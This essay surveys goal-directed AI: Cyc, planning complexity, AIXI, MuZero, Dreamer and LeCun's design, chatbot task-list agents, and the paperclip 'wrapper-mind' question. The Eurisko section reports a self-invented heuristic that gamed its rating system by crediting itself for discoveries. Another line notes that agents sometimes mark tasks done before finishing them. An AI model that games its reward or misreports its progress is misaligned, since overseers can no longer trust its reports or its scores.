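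McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. In the blocks world, one rule would be that moving x onto y works unless something prevents it. Other rules would list the obstacles: x or y isn't a block, something is sitting on one of them, or x is too heavy. If none of these follows from its facts, the program assumes that the move will work. If it later learns that x is glued to the table, it can withdraw that conclusion.

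A program that uses circumscription can infer that a glued object won't move only if somebody has written a rule that glue prevents movement. Circumscription provides a logic for handling exceptions, but people still have to supply the exceptions.

### The cost of writing it all down

Cyc, the largest attempt to supply such knowledge, began in 1984 under the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff decided what to write. They took ordinary sentences and looked for things the writer had assumed any reader would know. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" means the horse's. If "roof" replaces "head", they know it means the barn's. So Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then looked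 for related facts, such as that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. They also tried to state each fact as generally as possible, since most of these facts are true of other animals too.

A good generalization could save an enormous amount of work. Cyc's staff wanted it to infer that no moose is a mouse, and 10,000 common kinds of living things yield on the order of a hundred million such statements. The staff replaced all of these statements with one rule about biological classification, under which Cyc assumes that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

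Even with such shortcuts, the work took a few million hours. Hiring more people didn't help much, because larger teams generally got less done in total. By the usual count, Cyc reached about 30 million assertions at a cost of 200 million dollars. That is a little under seven dollars each, which is cheap, but nobody knew how many assertions would be enough.

### Brittleness

A program is *brittle* if it works well on the cases its authors had in mind but fails absurdly on cases just outside them. In a standard example from the 1980s, a medical program diagnoses a rusty car with measles because the user has reported reddish spots and the program has no rule that cars don't catch diseases.

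Cyc was meant to fix this by giving programs the general knowledge they lacked, but it had the same problem. It once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Its staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

That gap is easy to fill once someone has seen the silly answer. But filling it doesn't show how many others remain, and a system meant for unfamiliar tasks will keep running into them.

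### How hard planning is

Even a program with all the right facts has to find a plan in reasonable time. If n facts can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Ten facts give 1,024 situations, and 100 facts give about 10³⁰. *Computational complexity of classical planning* (Helmert, 2009) explains that a planner can find a plan in time that grows only polynomially with the number of situations (as its square or cube, for example). But a page of text can describe 10³⁰ situations, so polynomial growth doesn't ensure that the planner will finish in reasonable time.

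Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. Researchers expect that no method solves all such problems in polynomial time, although this was unproven when Bylander wrote.

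The proof has two parts. The first shows that planning needs only modest memory. Bylander describes a procedure that checks whether a plan of at most N steps leads from situation A to situation B. It tries every possible midpoint M, checking whether N/2 steps lead from A to M and another N/2 from M to B. It splits each half in the same way until it reaches single steps. The procedure has to store only about log₂ N situations at a time. With 100 facts, the shortest plan has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so storing about 100 situations is enough, though the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

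Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning each step of an arbitrary memory-limited computation into a planning action. A planner that could quickly solve every planning problem could therefore quickly solve every other problem in PSPACE.

This remains true even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues are still investigating the case with one of each (*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, 2026).

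Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". They make it very unlikely that any planner could be fast on every problem, but they concern the worst cases. A slightly modified blocks world, for example, is easy because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, though finding the shortest plan is harder. Bylander also deliberately left out rules of thumb that work on most problems but not all.

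More importantly for the capability claim, the theorem applies to any machine that tries to solve the problem. Bylander notes that the type of planner makes no difference, nor does whether the actions are written out explicitly. A trained network or a person faces the same worst cases, so the theorem can't show that goal-stack designs will do worse than the alternatives. One result does count somewhat against means-ends analysis, the method in GPS. Of the easy classes of problem that Bylander found, only the one where actions have no preconditions seemed easy for this method, and there it would never need to set a subgoal to make an action possible.

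### Eurisko runs out of steam

Before Lenat set out to write millions of facts, he built the Automated Mathematician in the 1970s. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. It rediscovered several ideas, including prime numbers, but then began producing trivial arithmetic. Lenat concluded that it had found all it could with its heuristics.

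Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could invent new heuristics. According to *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023), he expected its heuristics to work for basically anything human-like thinking could handle. In 1981 it helped him win a tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, while Lenat brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Every morning Lenat removed heuristics he thought were bad, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

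Eurisko also produced a heuristic that exploited its rating system. The program rated each heuristic partly by the discoveries it had contributed to, and this one earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable idea turned up. Lenat eventually put some of the code where the program couldn't modify it. The episode gives some reason to doubt that a self-modifying machine will correct its own goals.

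Eurisko eventually stalled too. Inventing heuristics required heuristics about heuristics, and these also stopped producing anything new. Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge, and that someone would have to type that knowledge in.

### Priming the pump

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains the plan as a way around a circular problem. A program could learn common sense by reading, but it can't read properly without common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Lenat believed that statistics about words couldn't resolve such cases, so he planned to "prime the pump" by hand with about a million axioms (basic statements that the program takes as given). He expected this to be enough for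 Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s, though he says he knew from the start that there was "little chance of success".

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, Douglas Lenat's team had written a million axioms for Cyc. They covered facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat had expected this much knowledge to let Cyc start learning on its own. It didn't, but he kept forecasting that it would.

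| Year | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc will have enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 | People went on entering knowledge by hand |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In a 2006 test, only about half of Cyc's translations from English into its own notation were correct |
| 2001 | Volunteers on the internet will help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007 | It had about 30 million some 15 years after that date |
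| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done and ready for commercial work | In 2023 people still checked every axiom before it went in |

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for this failure. In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. It eventually got 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years, but Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, finds no evidence that it ever showed general intelligence.

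Cyc's reasoning also became less general as the system grew. It had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question, and specialized reasoners for things like quadratic equations and chemical formulas. Lenat and Marcus report that more than a million queries in a row reached the general prover and timed out. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. By 2023 it had more than 1,100 specialized reasoners. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. That may be sensible engineering, but a robustly general system would not need new engineering for each kind of task.

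There are at least two explanations for why Cyc never learned to read. The threshold might be higher than Lenat thought. Or, as Liu suspects, much of what sentences convey might not fit into logical notation. We can't tell from Cyc which explanation is right, partly because the company behind it was so secretive. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to the symbolic approach, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

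Some of the people who worried most about AI didn't expect hand-built knowledge to produce general intelligence either. Yudkowsky, whose smiley-face story Loosemore attacks, admired Eurisko but wrote that Lenat then started "wasting his life on Cyc". A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias defended Lenat's theory as quite plausible. Yudkowsky may have been wrong about what his scenarios assumed, but he plainly didn't think they needed anything like Cyc.

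### Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that common sense can't be a collection of facts and rules. His argument starts from the problem of telling which facts are relevant. A robot with a teacup can tell which facts matter if it recognizes that its job is to clean the cupboard. It might recognize this from a bucket and a cloth on the floor. But to pay attention to the bucket rather than the wallpaper, it has to recognize some wider context, which raises the same problem again. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

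Supporters of rule-based AI can reply that the regress stops somewhere. Dreyfus's defenders answer that AI's successes came in domains like chess, where the things that could matter are fixed in advance.

The regress is a real problem for a program that decides what is relevant by consulting written rules. It is less of a problem for a trained network, where learned weights, rather than written rules, determine how much each part of the input affects the result. Some philosophers think a version of the problem arises there too, but chatbots handle shifting contexts well enough to suggest that explicit rules of relevance aren't necessary.

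The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to the trouble with stored descriptions by largely getting rid of them. His robots of the 1980s and early 1990s had layers of simple behaviors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robots detected a chair when they got close to it, so they didn't have to store its location and keep it up to date.

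Dreyfus thought that Brooks's approach would "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", since the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. The robots didn't become generally intelligent. The systems that did become broadly competent learned largely from text and had no bodies, which counts against the view that intelligence must be built up from moving around in the world. Brooks's proposed replacement for hand-written knowledge was less convincing than his and Dreyfus's criticisms of it.

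### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against hand-building knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built what they knew about the subject into their systems. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then leveled off. General methods that could use ever more computing power eventually outperformed this approach by a wide margin.

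Language later followed the same pattern. Lenat thought a program needed a great deal of common sense before it could work out who feared violence in the sentence about the demonstrators. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely without anyone first giving them a million axioms. This is strong evidence against Lenat's reason for thinking hand-building was unavoidable.

The fact that learned systems have overtaken hand-built ones isn't evidence that hand-building can't work. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, judged positions with a hand-written formula until 2020, and it was already far better than any human. Its developers then added a small trained network, which made it stronger still. Chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, so this doesn't show that hand-building would also work for everything else.

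The essay is also compatible with goals and planning. Sutton names learning and search as two methods that make good use of more computing power, and a program that searches through possible moves for a way to win is pursuing an explicit goal. His lesson therefore supports the capability claim about hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a planner that learns its world model.

### Where hand-built knowledge earns its keep

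Hand-written rules have made money in narrow fields for decades. The computer manufacturer DEC reportedly saved $40 million a year with XCON, an expert system. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient.

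In another project with the clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Lenat and Marcus recount that Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation through a protein and several further steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records. It seems better to use Cyc's logic to test links suggested by statistics than to wait until Cyc can read.

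Lenat and Marcus propose similar partnerships with chatbots. Cyc could check a chatbot's statements, supply obvious truths for its training, draw further conclusions from a conversation and explain the reasoning behind an answer. A chatbot could in turn translate English into Cyc's notation. An early attempt with GPT-3 looked impressive until the team noticed that the translation had a date, rather than a person, touching a blue object in Paris. Lenat and Marcus's examples of chatbot blunders, such as not knowing whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. Their argument for reasoning that people can audit holds up better.

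Planning research has moved just as quickly. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, in five settings that included blocks and elevators. Even the best models didn't plan robustly, and the paper recommended combining them with classical planners. In such *neurosymbolic* hybrids, which join trained networks to symbolic programs, the language model might supply rules of thumb or knowledge about the setting while the planner searches systematically. Months later, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reported the result stated in its title. If networks can match planners at planning, the case for hybrids depends more on guarantees than on ability. A classical planner's plan is correct as long as its description of the world is, whereas a language model's plan has to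 be checked separately.

Some researchers still want to build a successor to Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource "still persists in AI". The paper's 32 authors include Cyc veterans and Denny Vrandečić, who founded Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit. Such a resource could be very useful to other AI systems without becoming intelligent itself.

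### What would justify "never"

Repeated failures can make success look unlikely, but showing that success is impossible requires an argument that covers every possible attempt. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general AI of any kind is impossible. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. They think this can't be done because that system is complex, meaning that no mathematical model can predict its behavior well enough. Loosemore also appeals to complexity, but he uses it to recommend one design over another.

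Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. They repeatedly write that no "known" or "existing" model will do, which doesn't show that no possible model will. Rapaport also denies that a machine would need to copy the brain or predict the world perfectly. A self-driving car, for example, can be worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

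The same reply works against the narrower claim that hand-built knowledge can never produce general intelligence. Bylander's theorem can't prove that claim, since it applies to people as well. Dreyfus's regress would come closer to proving it, but only if someone showed that the regress can't end in imperfect but good enough rules. The record supports the capability claim, which says only "may never", but not Loosemore's later, stronger version.

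Building general intelligence by hand is probably possible in principle, because a trained network is a finite list of numbers and a program that uses them, and people could type in both. But they would not know which numbers to type without training a network first. The obstacle is how much people can work out and write down in a reasonable time, and Cyc is good evidence about that. Cyc is weaker evidence about a system in which a language model drafts the rules and people only check them, though most of the knowledge in such a system would no longer be hand-built.

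## Explicit goals combined with learned knowledge

The old systems had both explicit goals and hand-built knowledge, so their failure doesn't show which of the two caused it. Systems that have explicit goals but learn their knowledge are a better test. Researchers have built many of these, and the results suggest that the hand-built knowledge was the main problem.

### AIXI

The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical machine that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised but that nobody can build. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, and its one explicit goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that arrives with each observation. In chess, it could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

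AIXI treats every possible computer program as a guess about how the world works. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole design in one line, which is easier to read as two:

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

Here aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that follow it, m is the last step, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations get more weight. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already observed get none. In the second line, each "max" is a choice of action and each Σ is an average over the observations and rewards that might follow. The result is the first action of the best plan for AIXI's remaining steps. This is the expected-utility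 rule with total reward as the utility and a weighted collection of programs as the world model.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its observations. One is 10 bits long and the other is 12, so the shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80% to 20%. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise. The right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer program is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left.

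No computer can carry out this calculation in general. There are infinitely many programs to consider, some of them run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. Hutter described AIXI as computable in the limit, meaning a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody would know when it had. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the usual version, with an unlimited future, is not computable even in this sense. One obstacle is that it can be impossible to establish that two actions are exactly equally good. The other is that the usual definition of value assumes the agent survives forever. The calculation becomes computable in the limit if value is defined differently and the agent accepts a nearly optimal action.

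AIXI shows that an agent with an explicit, fixed goal can be completely general, at least in theory. Hutter doesn't build in any facts or logic. He expects AIXI to learn logical reasoning if that helps it collect reward.

But this is only limited support for explicit goals. With unlimited computing power, a program can play perfect chess just by trying every line of play, so success under those conditions is weak evidence about which designs work on real computers. AIXI is also optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent earns more expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but that another agent may do better in a particular environment. The theory also depends on an assumption that Loosemore rejects. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's fuller account, starts from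 the observation that every task requiring intelligence can be framed as maximizing expected utility. A proof that AIXI is the most intelligent agent in this sense won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence is something else.

Researchers built a scaled-down version that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. That was impressive in 2011, but the system was far from a general agent.

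### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero took the same combination much further. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, but its programmers supplied the rules, and a game engine calculated exactly how the board would look after each move it considered. MuZero learns its own model of the game and uses it to search. Both programs search, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the model as the key difference between them.

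Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions. MuZero uses them like this:

1. The representation function turns the recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
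3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates how promising each move is and how much reward will follow in total.
4. The search strings these predictions together into imagined futures, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero then picks a move, favoring those that the search explored most.

The search can't explore everything, so it gives each move a score and follows the highest:

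score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is the prediction function's initial estimate of how promising it is, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried move A 14 times and move B twice. A has a value of 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0.6, while B has 0.4 for both. A scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B scores about 0.4 + 0.67 = 1.07. The search tries B next because it has tried B much less often than A.

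Training adjusts all three functions at once so that the predicted rewards match the rewards MuZero received, the predicted totals match the eventual outcomes, and the initial estimates match the moves the search favored. This doesn't require a hidden state to resemble a board. A person could read "box B is at location b" in STRIPS's world model, but MuZero's model has no such sentences.

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score 2,041% of a human tester's. The previous best, 1,921%, came from a program that didn't plan, and earlier planning programs had done badly on Atari.

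MuZero's goal is explicit, though indirectly. The game provides the score during training, and the finished program chooses moves using its own learned estimates of that score. These estimates come from identifiable parts of the system, and nothing MuZero learns can change what earns points. So MuZero combines an explicit, fixed goal with search over plans, and it reached superhuman play with almost no hand-built knowledge. This is good evidence against blaming explicit goals when systems built around them fail to become robustly general.

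Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately on each game, and a copy that had learned Go couldn't play chess, so MuZero isn't evidence of robust generality.

The learned model also has a weakness that AlphaZero's game engine didn't. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then used the agents' models to predict how well various strategies would do. The predictions got worse as the strategies moved further from the ones that had produced the training data. The P(a) term in the formula reduces the effect of these errors by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. But that also limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. The model's inaccuracy on unfamiliar strategies is a handicap for a system that is supposed to handle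 new tasks.

### Whether a narrow goal can teach broad concepts

Some people doubt that this approach could scale up to the real world. Every stone on a Go board affects who wins, so a program trained to win learns about the whole board. But most of the world is irrelevant to making paperclips. A system trained to make them would never learn what a dog is, for example, because dogs have almost nothing to do with paperclips. Producing an occasional paperclip also wouldn't give the system enough information to determine which of its millions of internal settings to improve.

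This is a good objection to a system that learns only from its score. MuZero is close to such a system, because its model keeps only what helps it predict rewards, values and good moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since the model doesn't waste capacity on irrelevant details. In an open world, the same selectivity could leave the system with rather little knowledge.

But an agent with a narrow goal can also learn from signals other than reward. AIXI discards every program that mispredicts any observation, so it would learn about the dogs it saw even if only paperclips earned reward.

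*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical example, DreamerV3. It has a world model, a "critic" that estimates how good each predicted outcome is, and an "actor" that chooses actions. The world model learns to reconstruct what the agent sees as well as predict rewards, so it can learn even when rewards are rare. The actor practises on 16-step sequences predicted by the world model. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Atari. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

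Dreamer 4 separates knowledge from goals more thoroughly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on video before adding the task as a separate input. Information flows only from the world model to the part that chooses actions, so the task can affect the predictions only through those actions. Dreamer 4 found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recordings and practice simulated by its world model.

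The objection shows that a general system probably needs to learn about the world from something richer than its goal, as most developers now accept, but it doesn't rule out explicit goals.

To add the goal later, Dreamer 4's designers trained part of the network to predict rewards from labelled examples, and the agent then practised earning as much of this predicted reward as possible. This makes the goal a learned network that could be wrong about unfamiliar situations, much like the smiling-face detector in Yudkowsky's story.

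DreamerV3 is also hard to classify as a system with an explicit goal. Its designers wrote down a goal, which shaped the actor during training and imagined practice. But when it plays, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead or consulting the reward. By the definition used for MuZero, the finished player therefore has no explicit goal when it acts.

Other agents still plan as they go. One of them, TD-MPC2, learned 80 control tasks with a single model, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The survey also reports a persistent limitation, that small prediction errors build up over long plans. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step prediction has only about a 37% chance of being entirely right.

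### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build general AI around explicit goals and a learned world model. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a machine that chooses actions by minimizing a cost:

total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₜ)

The world model predicts the states s₁ to sₜ that would follow from a series of actions, and C gives each state a number that is higher for worse states. The machine adjusts the planned actions to make the total as low as it can. One part of C is built in and fixed, and plays roughly the role of pain and hunger in an animal. Another part learns to estimate how bad future states will be, and a further component sets up the machine for the current task. The world model predicts an abstract description of what will happen rather than every pixel, so it can leave out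 details like the exact movement of leaves.

LeCun's machine would have an explicit, ultimately fixed goal and search over plans, but its knowledge would be learned rather than built by hand, except for what goes into the built-in costs. LeCun is a prominent critic of the idea that chatbots alone will lead to human-level AI, so someone can distrust current systems without distrusting explicit goals. He also thinks explicit objectives would make AI safer.

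Researchers have built parts of this design. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes recent world models that only predict future states and don't predict reward at all. The goal is a picture of the desired result. To get a robot to put a cup on a shelf, for example, the program would take a picture of the cup on the shelf and then:

- generate many random sequences of movements;
- use the world model to predict where each one leads;
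- compare each predicted result with the picture, and try variations on the best sequences;
- carry out the start of the winning sequence, look again and replan.

Assran and colleagues, working with LeCun at Meta, used this kind of planning in 2025 to make robot arms pick up and place objects in labs where the team had collected no training data. The team didn't have to write down what "pick up" requires and changes, which the designers of STRIPS did for each action.

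A picture is a limited way to state a goal, though. It can show a cup on a shelf but not "tidy up without waking the baby". In late 2026, LeCun's approach is still a research programme. It has produced working planners for physical tasks, but the most general systems are chatbots and agents built on them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports growing interest in world models but notes that researchers don't agree on what the term covers. LeCun's design could still prove to be the better route to general AI. So far it is a reason to think that explicit goals and learned models work well together, but it hasn't been tested on nearly as wide a range of tasks as a general system would have to handle.

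### The world-model theorem

The systems discussed so far have world models because their designers built them in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach enough different goals must have a world model, even if its designers didn't build one in.

The proof concerns a simplified world. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, the odds don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of subgoals, with alternatives allowed. A maintenance robot might have the goal of either carrying out each step of a repair in order or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Now take an agent that, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible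 agent would. Anyone who can observe its choices can then work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at depth 101 and about 2 at depth 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

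In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The agent can aim for the door to open on at most three of its next ten tries, or on more than three. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the threshold of three and noting where the agent's choice switches. The agent's choices contain this information even if nobody can find a model by looking inside the agent.

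Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their environment.

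The theorem counts against Rodney Brooks's hope that robots could become intelligent without an internal model of the world. However, an agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model. Even an agent with a model may know very little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the same formula at depth 101 allows an error of almost 0.5 percentage points, several times the probability.

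The theorem doesn't show whether the model should be learned or hand-built. A planner would satisfy it equally well if programmers had typed in the correct probabilities. The case against entering them by hand rests on the history of projects like Cyc.

The theorem leaves the role of explicit goals even more open. Its agents receive a goal as an input, so the goal has a definite location but changes with every request. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent has a utility function or searches through plans, and they stress that they have shown only that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system could meet the theorem's conditions with a goal stack, LeCun's cost function, or a single network that maps each request directly to an action.

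### Accepting any goal

Some writers on AI risk define generality as this ability to take a goal as input. They call a system *goal-complete* if it can accept any goal and steer effectively towards it. The term is modelled on *Turing-complete*, which describes a machine that can run any program.

They also expect AI to repeat the history of computer hardware. In the 1970s the video game Breakout had specially designed circuits. Later games ran as software on general-purpose chips, and now even a microwave oven usually contains one. In the same way, developers would stop building a separate AI for each purpose and build one that takes the purpose as an input.

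The definition fails if "any goal" is taken literally, because for every goal that going left would achieve, there is an opposite goal that going right would achieve. Averaged over all possible goals, a brilliant planner does no better than a machine that acts at random. This is a version of a no-free-lunch theorem. Nearly all of those goals are gibberish that nobody will ask for, such as a list of exact positions for every atom. But if "any goal" is narrowed to something like "the wide range of goals that people might state", goal-completeness becomes a matter of degree, unlike Turing-completeness, which a machine either has or lacks.

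Engineers have raised a more practical objection to the analogy. General-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and extremely reliable, whereas an AI that thinks at length before it acts is hard to debug. An engineer designing a system to steer a bus may reasonably prefer something simpler. The objection is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. For writing, programming and research, however, developers have already moved a long way towards one system that takes its task as an input.

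Goal-completeness helps answer the narrow-goal objection, because a general system doesn't need to have learned everything in pursuit of one goal. But a machine that will work on whatever goal it receives differs from the one in the paperclip story, because its goal is explicit at any given moment but not fixed.

### Task lists in chatbot-based agents

The to-do list kept by a chatbot-based agent is the nearest thing to a goal stack in wide use today. When the agent receives a request, it writes a list of tasks, works on one with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the results and updates the list, crossing off finished items and splitting any that turn out to be too big.

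The procedure resembles Newell and Simon's but differs in what the items mean. STRIPS could check "B on C" against its world model, but an agent's list might contain "find out why the login page is slow", which has no formal test. A trained network has to determine what the item means, what would count as progress and when to cross it off.

A learned model can interpret a vague goal reasonably, which partly answers Loosemore's complaint about untestable goals such as "improve yourself". It can also misinterpret the goal or mark it as done before finishing it. Programmers often guard against this by adding an exact test, such as requiring new code to pass a set of automatic checks, which brings back a little of the old goal stack.

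Of the four properties that people associate with goal-stack AI, these agents clearly have only the explicit goal. Even the written goal may not fully describe what the agent pursues, since training also shapes the network's behavior in ways the list may not mention. Locking the original request so that the agent can't edit it doesn't make the goal fixed, because the agent can still change how it interprets the words. Agents search over plans only some of the time. An agent may write out three approaches and compare them, or it may start on the most obvious one. These agents rely only a little on hand-built knowledge.

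AI systems can now do very long pieces of work. Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026, including an AI converting a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and an AI finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers. No goal-stack system with hand-built knowledge did anything comparable.

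For the capability claim, this means that explicit goals did not hold the old designs back. A written goal and a list of subgoals work well when a learned model interprets them. A capable network might manage many of the same jobs without the list, so this success doesn't show that the list is essential. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory behind AIXI suggests combining a very good predictor with explicit planning. They consider it an open question how far today's agents work this way, and how far the networks have learned to make decisions on their own.

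### Peak ability and reliability

Those results show what AI can do at its best, while *Humanity's First Exam* measures how dependably models answer easy questions. The questions come in families of four. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Families with all 16 answers correct |
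|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of the drop from the first column to the second is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, a score of 97.8% would produce a perfect run of 16 only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it nearly always got wrong.

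In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key detail had changed. This closely resembles the brittleness of the old expert systems, although it happens far less often.

The scores don't directly predict how often an agent will fail. The models answered each question in one attempt, without tools, whereas an agent can run its code, notice an error and try again. But an agent that misreads a chart early in a long job may base all its later work on the mistake. The questions are also harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers tried them on models while writing the test and kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

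Four people answered one question from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, even though the researchers had excluded any question that more than one of the four got wrong. The best models did better than that on a single try. The volunteers weren't asked to answer 16 times, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

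## Whether general competence leads to a single fixed goal

In the paperclip story, the machine's goal stays the same whatever it learns, and all its abilities serve that goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) calls such a machine a *wrapper-mind* because its goal sits in an outer loop wrapped around everything else.

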